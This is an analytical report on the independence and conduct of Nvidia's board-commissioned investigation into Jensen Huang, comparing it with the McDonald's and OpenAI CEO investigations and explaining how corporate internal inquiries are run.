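Jason Schloetzer, an accounting scholar at Georgetown University, expected Huang to "stay, with less". He thought the board might appoint a clear second-in-command, discuss succession more openly and reshuffle its seats to signal stronger oversight. He did not foresee the resignation, but he was fairly close about the outcome. By late November, Huang was back in his job, and the board had its first chair and was looking for a chief compliance officer.

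Financial analysts disagreed about whether Huang would remain chief executive. Gary Black of the investment firm Future Fund doubted it, while Chris Weston of the broker Pepperstone did not expect the board to replace him, according to Reuters reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Inquiry Divides Analysts on Jensen Huang’s Future as CEO* (2026). Ryu Young-ho of NH Investment & Securities was more worried that a drawn-out inquiry might lead Nvidia to postpone investment decisions, which could hurt South Korean companies. His concern is a fair argument for a quick investigation, but a rushed one that nobody believed would not reassure investors for long.

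President Trump defended Huang on the day of the announcement, but his remarks left more room for bad news than the board's statement had. He called Huang "an honourable guy" who had done an amazing job for the country, according to AsiaOne's *Trump calls Nvidia's Huang 'honourable,' says he has not discussed allegations* (2026). He also said that he had not spoken to Huang about the allegations and that "you never know what is going on". He thought Huang "probably has an excuse for it", which people would have to hear.

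Trump was more definite on 9 November, the day the two men spoke. He told reporters he felt "very confident" Huang would "be in good shape", Kaloi reported. He also said he would not raise the case with China's president, Xi Jinping, when they met the following week.

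## Who runs the investigation: the directors' committee, Joon H. Kim and Wachtell Lipton

On 10 November, two days after the board opened the investigation, NVIDIA published a one-sentence statement from its independent directors. They announced that they had retained Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz, for "a thorough and independent investigation", but did not explain what would make it independent.

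An inquiry like this can lose its independence in three ways. The lawyers may have ties to the company or the executive, and so may the directors who oversee them. Even if the lawyers and directors are independent, someone with an interest in the result may control what the lawyers investigate, which records they see or what happens to their report. Kim has a strong reputation, but conflicted directors or a narrow mandate could still compromise the inquiry.

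### Joon H. Kim

Kim became a federal prosecutor in Manhattan in 2000 and was acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York from March 2017 to January 2018, according to *Korean American ex-prosecutor to lead Nvidia probe into CEO's spy scandal* (Park, 2026). Before that he was deputy to Preet Bharara, whom President Trump dismissed in March 2017. The office handles many of the country's biggest fraud, terrorism and espionage cases, so Kim should know what the Justice Department expects from a company's own lawyers. Nothing in this record suggests that he owes favours to Trump, who has backed Jensen Huang.

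His best-known investigation since then concerned Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. In 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, appointed Kim and the employment lawyer Anne Clark to examine allegations that Cuomo had sexually harassed women. They interviewed 179 people in about five months and concluded that Cuomo had harassed 11 women. He denied it and called the inquiry biased, but he resigned soon after James published the report.

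Kim showed in the Cuomo case that he will make findings against a powerful man. The directors must have known this when they chose him, which is some evidence that they wanted a credible inquiry. But he had advantages in that case that he lacks at Nvidia. James did not work for Cuomo, her investigators could issue subpoenas, and she wanted the findings to be public.

Kim was also very new to Wachtell. Law360's *Wachtell Lipton Taps Ex-US Atty For SDNY From Cleary* reports that Wachtell confirmed on 1 October that it had hired him from Cleary Gottlieb, another New York firm, after Wachtell's former co-chair William Savitt left in the summer. Six litigation partners had moved to rival firm Gibson Dunn, as Lewallen reported in *Wachtell strengthens litigation bench with rare lateral from Cleary* (2026). Kim has had little time to form loyalties to Wachtell's clients, but a proper conflict check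 would also have to cover his work at Cleary.

### Wachtell's usual work

Wachtell is best known for advising boards on mergers and takeover defense. Its founding partner Martin Lipton devised the "poison pill" in the 1980s, which makes a takeover far more expensive by letting a company's other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder acquires too many. The firm's average profit per partner was more than $12 million last year, according to a Reuters profile published by AsiaOne as *Wachtell, Nvidia's pick for Huang probe, built reputation in boardroom battles* (2026).

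Wachtell would find it harder to disappoint directors as a group, because they are its main clients. This matters little if the evidence points only to Jensen Huang, but more if Kim finds that the board ignored warnings, because other boards might be less likely to hire a firm known for embarrassing the directors who hired it. In a 2010 memo cited by AsiaOne, Lipton warned that such inquiries can grow beyond anyone's control and told companies to avoid expensive, open-ended ones, which can deepen a crisis. That is sensible advice for most companies, but it may worry anyone who wants every question about Megaspeed answered.

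Wachtell has done at least one comparable investigation. The National Basketball Association hired the firm after a 2021 news report about misconduct at the Phoenix Suns. Its lawyers interviewed 320 people over about ten months and found that the team's owner, Robert Sarver, had repeatedly used a racial slur and mistreated female employees. The league published the report, fined Sarver $10 million and suspended him for a year, and he then sold the team. Some critics thought the firm had been too lenient because it made no finding that racial or sexist hostility had motivated Sarver.

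The clients in the Suns and Cuomo investigations, the league and the attorney general, were outside the organisations under investigation and could publish the findings without criticising themselves. At Nvidia, Kim's clients are directors of the company, and some of the findings could be about them.

No earlier work by Kim or Wachtell for Nvidia or its directors has come to light. Reuters did not include Nvidia among the clients it named, but law firms rarely publish complete client lists. The directors could have said in their statement whether Kim or Wachtell had ever acted for the company, Jensen Huang or a board member.

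Reuters named OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as one of Wachtell's clients. The firm helped OpenAI defeat a lawsuit by Elon Musk in May. OpenAI depends heavily on Nvidia's chips, and the two companies have announced a partnership, so OpenAI has an interest in who runs Nvidia. The directors should know about this relationship, and ideally shareholders should too, but it does not disqualify Wachtell, because almost any firm able to handle this case will have clients that buy Nvidia's chips.

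### Which directors could oversee Kim

Nvidia had not named the members of the investigating committee by 13 November, YAC News noted, and does not appear to have named them since. The candidates can be found in Nvidia's proxy statement, the document a US company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, which gives each director's history, committees and shareholding. The table below uses figures from the 2026 edition, *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), with values based on the company's market value of $4.5 trillion on 9 November.

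| Director | On the board since | Shares, March 2026 | Approximate value | Points relevant to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Stevens | 1993–2006, 2008 | 34.1 million | $6.3 billion | Early investor; governance committee |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | 30.6 million | $5.7 billion | Early investor; audit committee |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | 7.0 million | $1.3 billion | Board chair since 12 November; governance and audit committees |
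| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | 2.5 million | $460 million | Chairs audit committee; finance chief of Synopsys when Jones led it |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | 369,000 | $68 million | Chairs compensation committee |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | 185,000 | $34 million | Chairs governance committee; ties to Cooley |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | 26,000 | $4.7 million | Son works at Nvidia; audit committee |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | 15,000 | $2.7 million | Governance committee |
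| Melissa Lora | 2023 | 1,800 | $0.3 million | Governance and audit committees |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Not listed | – | Due to join audit committee |

The shareholdings leave out awards that some directors have deferred. The dates match the New York Times's figure of 161 years of combined service if one excludes Jensen Huang and counts both of Stevens's terms. Stevens, Coxe, Jones and Seawell, who joined the board almost at the start, account for 126 of those years, and six others arrived much later.

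In May the board found that every director then serving, except Jensen Huang, was independent under the rules of Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares are listed. A director fails Nasdaq's test, for example, if the company has employed him in the past three years or paid him more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board work. An ordinary job for a relative does not count, so Shah passes although Nvidia paid her son about $265,000 last year. The test helps identify directors on the company's payroll, but it does not cover gratitude or friendship.

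Delaware's courts, which apply the company law that governs Nvidia, can look further. In *In re Oracle* (2003), a judge refused to defer to a committee of two Stanford professors who had recommended dropping a lawsuit over alleged insider trading. Neither professor depended on the defendants for a living, but one defendant taught at Stanford and others had donor ties to it, and the judge thought this could have influenced the professors. Several of Nvidia's directors have much closer ties to Jensen Huang than the professors had to those defendants. In 2025, Delaware changed its law to give more weight to an exchange's test of directors' independence in a transaction, though it is unclear how much this would help an investigating committee.

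The directors' own past decisions may be a bigger problem than their friendships. Nvidia's governance committee oversees trade compliance, monitors the anonymous tip line and sets procedures for complaints about breaches of the code of conduct. It met three times in the financial year to January 2026, and its topics included trade compliance. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed during that year. Kim would therefore want to ask the committee's members, among others, what the committee heard about Megaspeed and when.

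The findings may also hurt the directors themselves. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to set up systems that report serious legal risks, and to act on what those systems report. Shareholders could sue directors who ignored clear warnings. Before the scandal, senators had already raised "urgent questions" about the board's oversight of export compliance. Their June 2026 letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, cited recent smuggling indictments.

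Excluding the members of the governance committee, the early directors and Shah leaves only Hudson and Nora Johnson. Hudson has served for 13 years. Nora Johnson, a retired vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, joined a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and has no obvious stake in defending earlier decisions.

This screen is probably too strict. Dabiri and Lora joined the governance committee only after the annual meeting in June 2025, the month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list, so they bear little responsibility for the committee's earlier work. A committee of Nora Johnson, Lora and Dabiri would be fairly easy to defend. The board could also appoint a new director to lead the inquiry, as companies sometimes do when too many directors have conflicts.

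### Harvey Jones

Jones passes Nasdaq's test. He ran Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, and the board counts him among its financial experts. YAC News reported in mid-November that Nvidia had not said whether he was overseeing Kim. Even if he isn't, as chair he influences when the board discusses the inquiry and what it does with the results.

One argument for trusting him is that he has far more to gain from protecting the company than from keeping his seat. His shares are worth about $1.3 billion, while Nvidia paid him $363,809 for his board work last year. The 4.3% fall in the share price on 9 November cost him roughly $56 million, or about 150 years of that pay. A cover-up that later led to Nvidia losing its export licences would hurt him badly. He also has the knowledge of the business for which Nvidia's proxy statement called its experienced directors "a significant asset".

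The case against Jones is that he owes much of this fortune to Jensen Huang. They have served together for 33 years, and Jones may find it very hard to believe the worst about him. Jones may also believe that Nvidia's shares would fall sharply without its founder. With a billion dollars at stake, that would give him a reason to want Huang cleared.

Corporate governance specialists tend to worry about directors who serve for a long time. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School said directors should serve eight years at most, as Huamani and Chan reported in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Five of the ten directors other than Huang have exceeded that limit, Jones by 25 years. Britain's governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a sign that a director may no longer be independent. After Huang's reinstatement, Kathleen Day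 of Johns Hopkins University told Huamani and Chan that shareholders "should demand a new board".

The two arguments about Jones's shares can both be right. His large shareholding gives him a strong reason to find out privately whether secrets leaked, since that affects what his investment is worth, but a weaker reason to publish bad news, which would lower the share price. His long relationship with Huang is the more serious objection, and his shareholding can't offset it, however large it is. It would be better for him to stay off the investigating committee, and for the committee to decide without him what to publish.

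### Stephen Neal and Cooley

Before the directors hired Kim, people familiar with the inquiry told the Financial Times that Neal would probably lead it, according to Stanciuc. On paper he is the obvious choice, because he spent decades as a trial lawyer and has advised many boards and special committees, including on internal and government investigations. He joined Nvidia's board only in 2019, and his shareholding is small for an Nvidia director.

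Critics point to Neal's ties to Cooley, the law firm that incorporated Nvidia in 1993. He was Cooley's chief executive from 2001 to 2008 and is still its chairman emeritus and senior counsel. Tim Teter, now Nvidia's top lawyer, was a partner there for 20 years, according to YAC News, so he and Neal were longtime colleagues.

None of this breaches Nasdaq's rules. Under them, a director doesn't count as independent if he is a partner in a firm that receives more than 5% of its revenue or $200,000, whichever is higher, from the company. Cooley's revenue is roughly $2 billion a year, so even if Neal were still a partner, Nvidia could pay the firm nearly $100 million a year without affecting his independence under the rules. The proxy statement lists no payments to Cooley among the related-party transactions Nvidia had to disclose. Nvidia may still have paid the firm, because a company has to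 disclose such payments only if the director has a material interest in them.

Neal's connection with Teter is more troubling than his connection with Cooley. Teter has publicly defended Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed, and Kim will have to test those statements. If Neal leads the directors' committee, he will be judging the work of a former colleague. He will also be judging his own work, since he chairs the governance committee that oversees trade compliance.

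In June, before the crisis, shareholders voted about 2.2 billion shares against Neal, the most for any director, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. That is about 9% of all Nvidia's shares. The result is only weak evidence of dissatisfaction with Neal himself, because investors who dislike a company's governance often vote against whoever chairs the governance committee.

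He could still use his expertise to advise the committee on how to manage an investigation without voting on its conclusions, and Kim could then interview him like any other witness.

### Control over scope, access and the report

Even unconflicted directors and lawyers need authority to investigate. A written mandate would normally set out that authority, including the questions the lawyers must answer and whether they may pursue new ones that the evidence raises. Nvidia has not published one. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026), CNBC reported that the review would examine whether company secrets or national security had been compromised. If that were the whole mandate, Kim could fulfil it without deciding whether Huang had favoured Megaspeed or pursued relationships with employees, or whether the directors had missed warnings.

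Under Nvidia's existing rules, the board and its three permanent committees can hire outside advisers at the company's expense without management's consent. The committees do not need the board's consent either. If the investigating committee is a new body, however, its powers depend on the resolution that created it. It matters whether the committee can widen the inquiry or hire a second law firm without going back to a board that again includes Jensen Huang.

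Access to evidence also depends on small administrative matters. Shareholders write to Nvidia's board through Teter, the company secretary, who compiles their letters. This is normal, but a shareholder with information about Megaspeed might reasonably hesitate to send it to him. Nvidia has an independent hotline, but its recent failure to escalate some reports will not encourage people to use it. A direct address for Kim's team could be set up at little cost.

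| Subject | What Nvidia has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who investigates | Joon H. Kim and Wachtell Lipton |
| Who oversees them | "A committee of independent directors", without names |
| Jensen Huang's role | No part in choosing counsel, a spokesman said; promised to cooperate |
| Scope | "All available information", with no published mandate |
| Counsel's earlier work for Nvidia or its directors | Not addressed in the hiring statement |
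| Deadline | None; the board says the work will continue to its conclusion |
| Publication | No commitment to publish findings |

Some of these omissions are easy to defend. If there is a fixed deadline, a witness can stall until it passes, and people might learn from a detailed public mandate which records to worry about. Directors also have good legal reasons not to promise a full public report before they know what it will contain. Withholding the committee members' names is much harder to justify, because naming them would reveal nothing about the evidence, and shareholders cannot judge whether the members are independent without knowing who they are.

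Nvidia has since acknowledged failures by senior management in its filing of 4 December, although it is unclear whether this conclusion came from Kim's work. The filing shows that Nvidia can disclose unwelcome conclusions, so it is more likely to publish at least a summary, but the directors can still choose which conclusions to include.

If the investigation takes as long as the Cuomo or Suns one, it will finish between April and September 2027. Shareholders must nominate any candidates of their own for next year's board election by 26 March. Unless Kim works faster or the committee publishes something earlier, shareholders will have to decide whether to challenge the directors before learning what the investigation found.

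## How a board investigation of a chief executive is carried out

US law sets no procedure for a company's internal investigation, but most lawyers follow roughly the same steps. They decide which questions to answer, preserve the records, collect and read them, interview witnesses, review the transactions in question, and report to the directors. The Justice Department gives companies a reason to do this well. *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, its guidance for prosecutors deciding how to treat a company, asks whether internal investigations were "independent, objective, appropriately conducted, and properly documented".

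A mistake in the early steps can spoil the later ones, as it did at McDonald's in 2019.

### Steve Easterbrook at McDonald's

On 16 October 2019, McDonald's learned of an allegation that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, was having an inappropriate relationship with an employee. The independent directors told outside counsel to investigate. The employee described a consensual, non-physical relationship that consisted mainly of provocative text messages and video calls. Easterbrook confirmed this and said he had never had a sexual relationship with anyone else at the company. The lawyers searched his phone and found nothing to contradict him. On 26 October, the board decided to dismiss him.

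These details come from *McDonald's Corporation v. Stephen J. Easterbrook* (Slights, 2021), a Delaware court ruling made early in the lawsuit, when the judge had to accept the company's allegations as true.

The directors considered dismissing Easterbrook for cause, which would have cost him his severance pay. But they would have had to prove "dishonesty, fraud, illegality or moral turpitude", and they feared a long public lawsuit. They negotiated a departure without cause instead, on terms that the SEC (2023) valued at more than $40 million.

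In July 2020 McDonald's received an anonymous tip about a relationship between Easterbrook and another employee. The lawyers in 2019 had looked only at messages on his company phone, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *McDonald’s sues former CEO, accusing him of lying and fraud*. This time investigators searched his email account and found dozens of sexual photographs and videos, including pictures of three employees. He had sent them from his work address to his personal one and deleted the emails from his phone, apparently without realising that the company's servers kept copies.

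The second investigation also found that Easterbrook had approved a share award worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of these employees within days of a sexual encounter with her, according to company allegations described in *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

McDonald's sued Steve Easterbrook, its former chief executive, on 10 August 2020. McDonald's (2020) said in a *Form 8-K* that day that he had lied to the board and destroyed information, and that the directors would not have approved his severance if they had known. Easterbrook replied that the company should have known, because the evidence had been on its servers. The judge, Slights, thought Easterbrook could make that argument at trial but refused to dismiss the case, because a board might reasonably have relied on its chief executive's word.

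Easterbrook settled before trial in December 2021 and returned shares and cash worth over $105 million, as McDonald's (2021) reported in another *Form 8-K*. In January 2023 he accepted a $400,000 SEC penalty and a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC also found that McDonald's had failed to tell investors that it used its discretion in treating his dismissal as without cause. The SEC did not fine the company, citing its cooperation and its recovery of the money. Two SEC commissioners, Peirce and Uyeda (2023), opposed charging McDonald's at all and called it "the victim of Mr. Easterbrook's deception" in *Statement Regarding In the Matter of Stephen J. Easterbrook and McDonald's Corporation*.

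The chief executive of McDonald's deceived the lawyers in the first investigation because they accepted his denial without searching the company's own email, which would have exposed the lie. It is understandable that they stopped, since they had two accounts that agreed, a chief executive who was already leaving, and a board that wanted a quick result. But he had every reason to lie, and McDonald's eventually recovered his severance only because somebody sent in a tip.

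Wachtell, the firm now working for Nvidia's directors, represented McDonald's in the lawsuit, so it knows the harm a superficial search can do. William Savitt, the first Wachtell lawyer listed in the ruling, is among the partners who have since left the firm.

### Deciding what to investigate

The directors first decide how wide to make the inquiry. A narrow inquiry is quicker and cheaper and intrudes less on people who have done nothing wrong, while a very wide one may never finish. Directors often make the mistake of basing the mandate on the first allegation and not revising it when new ones emerge.

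From the start, Nvidia's board risked missing the same questions about pay and favouritism that McDonald's missed. It announced an inquiry into a suspected foreign intelligence effort, and by 13 November Reuters was reporting an affair with an employee, as Stanciuc noted. An affair may have nothing to do with espionage, but it raises those questions.

A mandate that fitted the known allegations would ask at least the following:

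- Did Jensen Huang give Alice Huang, or anyone else at Megaspeed, information that Nvidia or the government had not made public?
- Did their relationship affect which chips Megaspeed received, on what terms, or how closely Nvidia checked where they went?
- Did he influence the pay, promotion or duties of any employee with whom he had a relationship?
- Which managers and directors knew about any of this, when did they learn it, and what did they do?
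- Did he or anyone else mislead the board, investors or the government?

The committee should keep a dated record of every change to the mandate. If somebody later narrows the inquiry, the record will show who did it and why.

### Preserving and collecting the records

Next, the lawyers try to preserve evidence. They send everyone who might have relevant records a "legal hold", a written instruction to keep them, and the company's technicians switch off automatic deletion. The notice also alerts anyone guilty, so careful investigators copy the most important devices and accounts before they send it.

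Nvidia's directors hired Joon H. Kim 12 days after the spying allegation appeared on 29 October, so the investigation could not take anybody by surprise. Anyone with incriminating records had time to delete them, unless Nvidia had already issued a legal hold (an order to preserve records) because of the government's interest in Megaspeed. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, which should deter most people.

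Deletion also rarely removes every copy. An email may survive on a server, in a backup or in the recipient's account, and logs can show that somebody deleted it. Farrell Fritz, a New York law firm, used the Easterbrook case to make this point in *No Internal Investigation Is Complete Without ESI* (electronically stored information). Messages on apps that erase them automatically are much harder to recover.

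Nvidia owns its email system, laptops and work phones, so Kim's team can copy the records on them without asking Huang. They need his agreement to copy his personal phone. The usual compromise is for an independent specialist to copy the whole phone and search it for agreed names and dates, so that the lawyers see the relevant messages but not those to his family. Letting Huang or his own lawyer choose which messages to hand over would be a mistake, because nobody could tell what they had left out.

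Huang has promised to cooperate, and access to his phone is a good test of that promise. The directors had the most leverage before they reinstated him, and could have made access a condition of his return. They can still insist on it, but only by threatening to remove him soon after reinstating him.

Telephone and messaging companies are unlikely to help if he refuses. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to give private investigators the contents of a customer's messages without consent.

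### Interviewing witnesses

Lawyers usually read the main documents before they interview anyone important, and leave the chief executive until near the end. By then they can ask him about specific emails, and other witnesses have told them where his account may be weak. It can also make sense to question him early, before he learns what evidence they have, and again later. At McDonald's, the lawyers interviewed Easterbrook after collecting very little evidence, so they had nothing to challenge his denial with.

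Every interview begins with a warning named after *Upjohn* (1981), in which the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees at any level tell a company's lawyers. Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep communications with a lawyer for legal advice confidential. In *Upjohn*, the privilege belonged to the company. An employee may easily assume that the lawyer is there to protect her, so the lawyer has to tell her otherwise before she says anything.

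In 2009, a working group of the American Bar Association recommended wording for the warning that a company's lawyer gives an employee before interviewing her. The lawyer explains that he represents only the company, that the conversation is privileged, and that the company alone can decide to waive the privilege and disclose what she says. He also asks her to keep the conversation confidential. He cannot stop her from reporting the underlying facts to the authorities, and in 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality form that might have discouraged witnesses from doing so.

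Omitting the warning can cause trouble years later. In 2009 a federal judge barred prosecutors from using statements William Ruehle, the former finance chief of the chip company Broadcom, had made to the company's lawyers. The same firm had represented him personally, and the judge did not believe it had warned him properly. An appeals court reversed the decision because Ruehle knew his statements would go to Broadcom's auditors. A clear warning with a written record would have avoided most of the dispute.

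The warning makes some witnesses less candid, and Nvidia employees have good reason to be careful. The Justice Department has reportedly subpoenaed the company, so what they tell Kim's team could reach prosecutors. The committee cannot remove that risk, but it can let nervous witnesses bring their own lawyers and pay the legal fees. Employees may also worry that Huang will learn what they said. The committee can largely remove that worry by keeping interview notes from him and from the company's legal department, and by telling witnesses that it is doing so.

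### Reviewing transactions

Investigators check the decisions from which a chief executive's friends or lovers might have benefited, because people can lie in interviews and delete messages, but a payment or a shipment leaves records in several departments. In Easterbrook's case, once the lawyers knew about the relationship, the approval of the share award and its date were enough to show a serious conflict of interest.

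Kim's team would look for similar awards, promotions or unusual pay rises at Nvidia. The team would also examine how Megaspeed became an official cloud partner in 2023, who decided how many scarce chips it received, whether it paid on normal terms, and whether anyone overruled a credit or compliance check. Forensic accountants often do this work alongside the lawyers.

The lawyers should ask the people who handled the Megaspeed account what they thought Huang wanted, as well as looking for orders he signed. The head of a company that size rarely needs to give an order about a single customer. If sales staff had seen him with Alice Huang at a party, they might have favoured Megaspeed without his asking. If a sales manager did so to please him, that would be evidence of a real problem, even if Huang knew nothing about it.

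### Findings, reports and privilege

Company investigators commonly ask whether an allegation is more likely true than not, since they do not have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A careful report distinguishes allegations that the evidence disproves from those it leaves open. Directors under pressure may want to describe both as "no wrongdoing found", which wrongly suggests that the open allegations were disproved.

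Counsel can deliver the findings in writing or in a meeting. In a written report, the lawyers have to say exactly what they concluded and why. New directors can read it later and check whether the evidence supports it. But it gives prosecutors, regulators and shareholders' lawyers a single document to demand. An oral report is faster and leaves them much less to demand, but directors may remember it differently, and nobody who missed the meeting can check the reasoning.

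Attorney-client privilege often determines whether lawyers deliver their report in writing or orally. It can protect either kind of report if the company sought legal advice. In a 2014 case involving KBR, a federal appeals court held that legal advice need only be one of the investigation's significant purposes. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material that lawyers prepare for expected litigation. But a company usually loses the privilege if it gives the report to an outsider, so lawyers who expect the government to ask for a report may prefer not to write one.

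Reporting orally does not always preserve legal protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that the law firm Morgan Lewis had waived protection for interview notes by summarising them orally to the SEC. Privilege can fail in other ways too. In 2014 Delaware's highest court upheld an order requiring Walmart to give shareholders privileged documents about its internal inquiry into alleged bribery in Mexico. More recently, a court ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over communications with its in-house lawyers about why it deleted certain training data, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

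Privilege also covers less than companies sometimes imply. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. If Huang emailed Alice Huang a product schedule, that email does not become privileged because Kim later reads it. Under the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, a company can earn credit for cooperating without waiving privilege, provided it hands over the relevant facts.

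Nvidia's directors could therefore publish a factual account and keep their lawyers' advice private. Opponents might argue that the published part waived privilege over the rest, but careful drafting can reduce that risk, and the company can decide that public trust is worth the remaining risk. Privilege is a good reason for the directors to withhold Kim's view of their chances in a lawsuit, but a poor reason to withhold the dates on which Nvidia learned about problems at Megaspeed.

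### Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 crisis resembles Nvidia's more closely than the McDonald's case does, because both boards reinstated their chief executives before investigators had reported. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and agreed on 21 November to rehire him. A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then chose two lawyers from WilmerHale to review what had happened (OpenAI, 2023). Taylor and Summers had played no part in Altman's removal, which was an advantage, but they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, and a severe finding would have undermined that deal.

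WilmerHale began investigating OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 8 December 2023 and finished in March 2024. It conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's published summary. The company did not release the full report, according to *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. OpenAI wrote that the lawyers had briefed the committee several times, but did not mention a written report.

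According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him is very narrow. Few kinds of misconduct oblige a board to dismiss anyone, so the finding would be true even if he had badly misled the directors. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public announcement accurately described its reasons. This confirms that the directors believed their accusation that Altman lacked candour, but the published summary does not establish whether the accusation was true.

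Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, said in a joint statement that they had raised "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough" oversight with the investigators, O'Brien and Hadero reported.

In July 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give Elon Musk documents about Sam Altman's dismissal for his lawsuit against the company, Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. At the trial in May 2026, former director Helen Toner described a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

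The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). A verdict about timing does little to establish whether Altman was honest with his directors. More than two years after WilmerHale finished its investigation, the public still had two conflicting accounts and no detailed findings to check them against.

Nvidia's shareholders are entitled to expect more than the short summary OpenAI released, because Nvidia is a public company and OpenAI was private. OpenAI's directors may have felt that the summary served the company well, since it ended the immediate crisis, Altman stayed, and the business grew enormously. If Nvidia publishes a similar summary, shareholders should check whether the board directly answers the questions about Huang's conduct or only concludes that he can keep his job.

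### Testing whether confidential information passed

Nvidia has not disclosed how Kim's team is investigating a possible leak to Alice Huang, so this section analyzes how the team could do it.

The lawyers would build a single timeline showing when Jensen Huang learned each piece of nonpublic information, every known contact between him and Alice Huang, and what Megaspeed, its customers or Chinese chip companies did afterwards. A leak becomes more plausible if someone acted on a secret soon after the two met and before they could have learned it another way.

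Their dinner in Taipei was on 22 May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The investigators could find out whether Jensen Huang already knew at the dinner that a ban was likely, and whether Megaspeed rushed through orders, asked for earlier deliveries or moved equipment before the ban. If it did, someone may have tipped it off. But Nvidia's own questions might also have alerted Megaspeed, so the lawyers would have to check what the sales and compliance staff had told it by then.

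Coincidences are a serious problem for this method. Suppose, for illustration, that the two met six times in two years and that Megaspeed made 20 important purchasing decisions in the same period. The two weeks after each meeting add up to 12 weeks out of 104. If the decisions were spread at random, two or three would fall in those weeks anyway. An investigator who started with the meetings and looked for suspicious decisions would almost certainly find some.

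Ideally, one group would list Megaspeed's unusual decisions without knowing when the meetings took place, and another would compare the dates. The lawyers should also check whether similar customers made the same decisions at the same time. Distinctive mistakes are stronger evidence than timing. If an internal Nvidia draft gave the wrong launch date for a product, and Megaspeed planned around that date, Megaspeed probably got it from someone who had seen the draft.

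Different people hold the evidence, and Kim can require only Nvidia and its staff to produce it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can Kim's team get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product plans, supply decisions and board papers | Nvidia | Yes |
| Jensen Huang's work email, calendar and company devices | Nvidia | Yes, apart from anything lost before collection |
| His personal phone and accounts | Jensen Huang | Only if he agrees |
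| Records of travel, dinners and visitors | Nvidia, Jensen Huang, hotels and restaurants | Nvidia's share, and whatever others volunteer |
| Megaspeed's orders and Nvidia's inspection notes | Nvidia | Yes |
| Megaspeed's internal messages and customer contracts | Megaspeed | Only if Megaspeed shares them |
| Alice Huang's messages and recollections | Alice Huang | Only if she agrees |
| Intercepted messages and intelligence assessments | US intelligence agencies | Only if the government chooses to share them |
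| Anything that reached Chinese officials | The Chinese government | Almost certainly not |

Most of the evidence that would settle the question is in the lower half of the table. Unlike Congress and the public agencies also investigating, a law firm has no subpoena power of its own, and it has no right to see classified assessments. Kim's past as a senior prosecutor does not give him that right, because access requires a current security clearance and an official decision that the person needs the information. Even if the government briefed him, he might be unable to tell all the directors what he had learned, let alone the public.

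A finding of "no evidence" can mean very little if the search was unlikely to find a leak. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that Jensen Huang passed on confidential information. If the search would catch nine leaks out of ten, finding nothing should reduce that estimate to about 2%. If it would catch only three out of ten, because most leaks would have happened in conversation or on a personal phone, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters what the lawyers searched.

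If Kim's team finds no leak, he could make that finding much more informative by listing the devices and accounts the team copied, the period it covered, and the people who refused to talk. He could do so without revealing legal advice or anything private about Huang's family. If the directors announce that they found no leak but do not say whether anyone independent examined Huang's personal phone, shareholders should not be very reassured.

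## Huang's resignation and reinstatement while the investigation was open

Jensen Huang was still chief executive when Nvidia's directors hired Joon H. Kim to investigate him on 10 November. Huang had resigned by 12 November and was back in charge on 23 November. These changes affected how much power the company had over him and how safe his subordinates would feel talking about him.

### What a board can do with an executive under investigation

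Directors can leave an executive in full charge, limit his duties, put him on leave, accept his resignation or dismiss him. They usually have to choose before they know whether the allegation is true.

Leaving Huang in charge disrupts the business least and treats him as innocent, which he may be. But his subordinates then have to discuss him with investigators while he decides their pay. Even without a threat from him, a manager who hopes for a promotion can work out what is safe to say. He may also learn in ordinary meetings which records the lawyers have requested.

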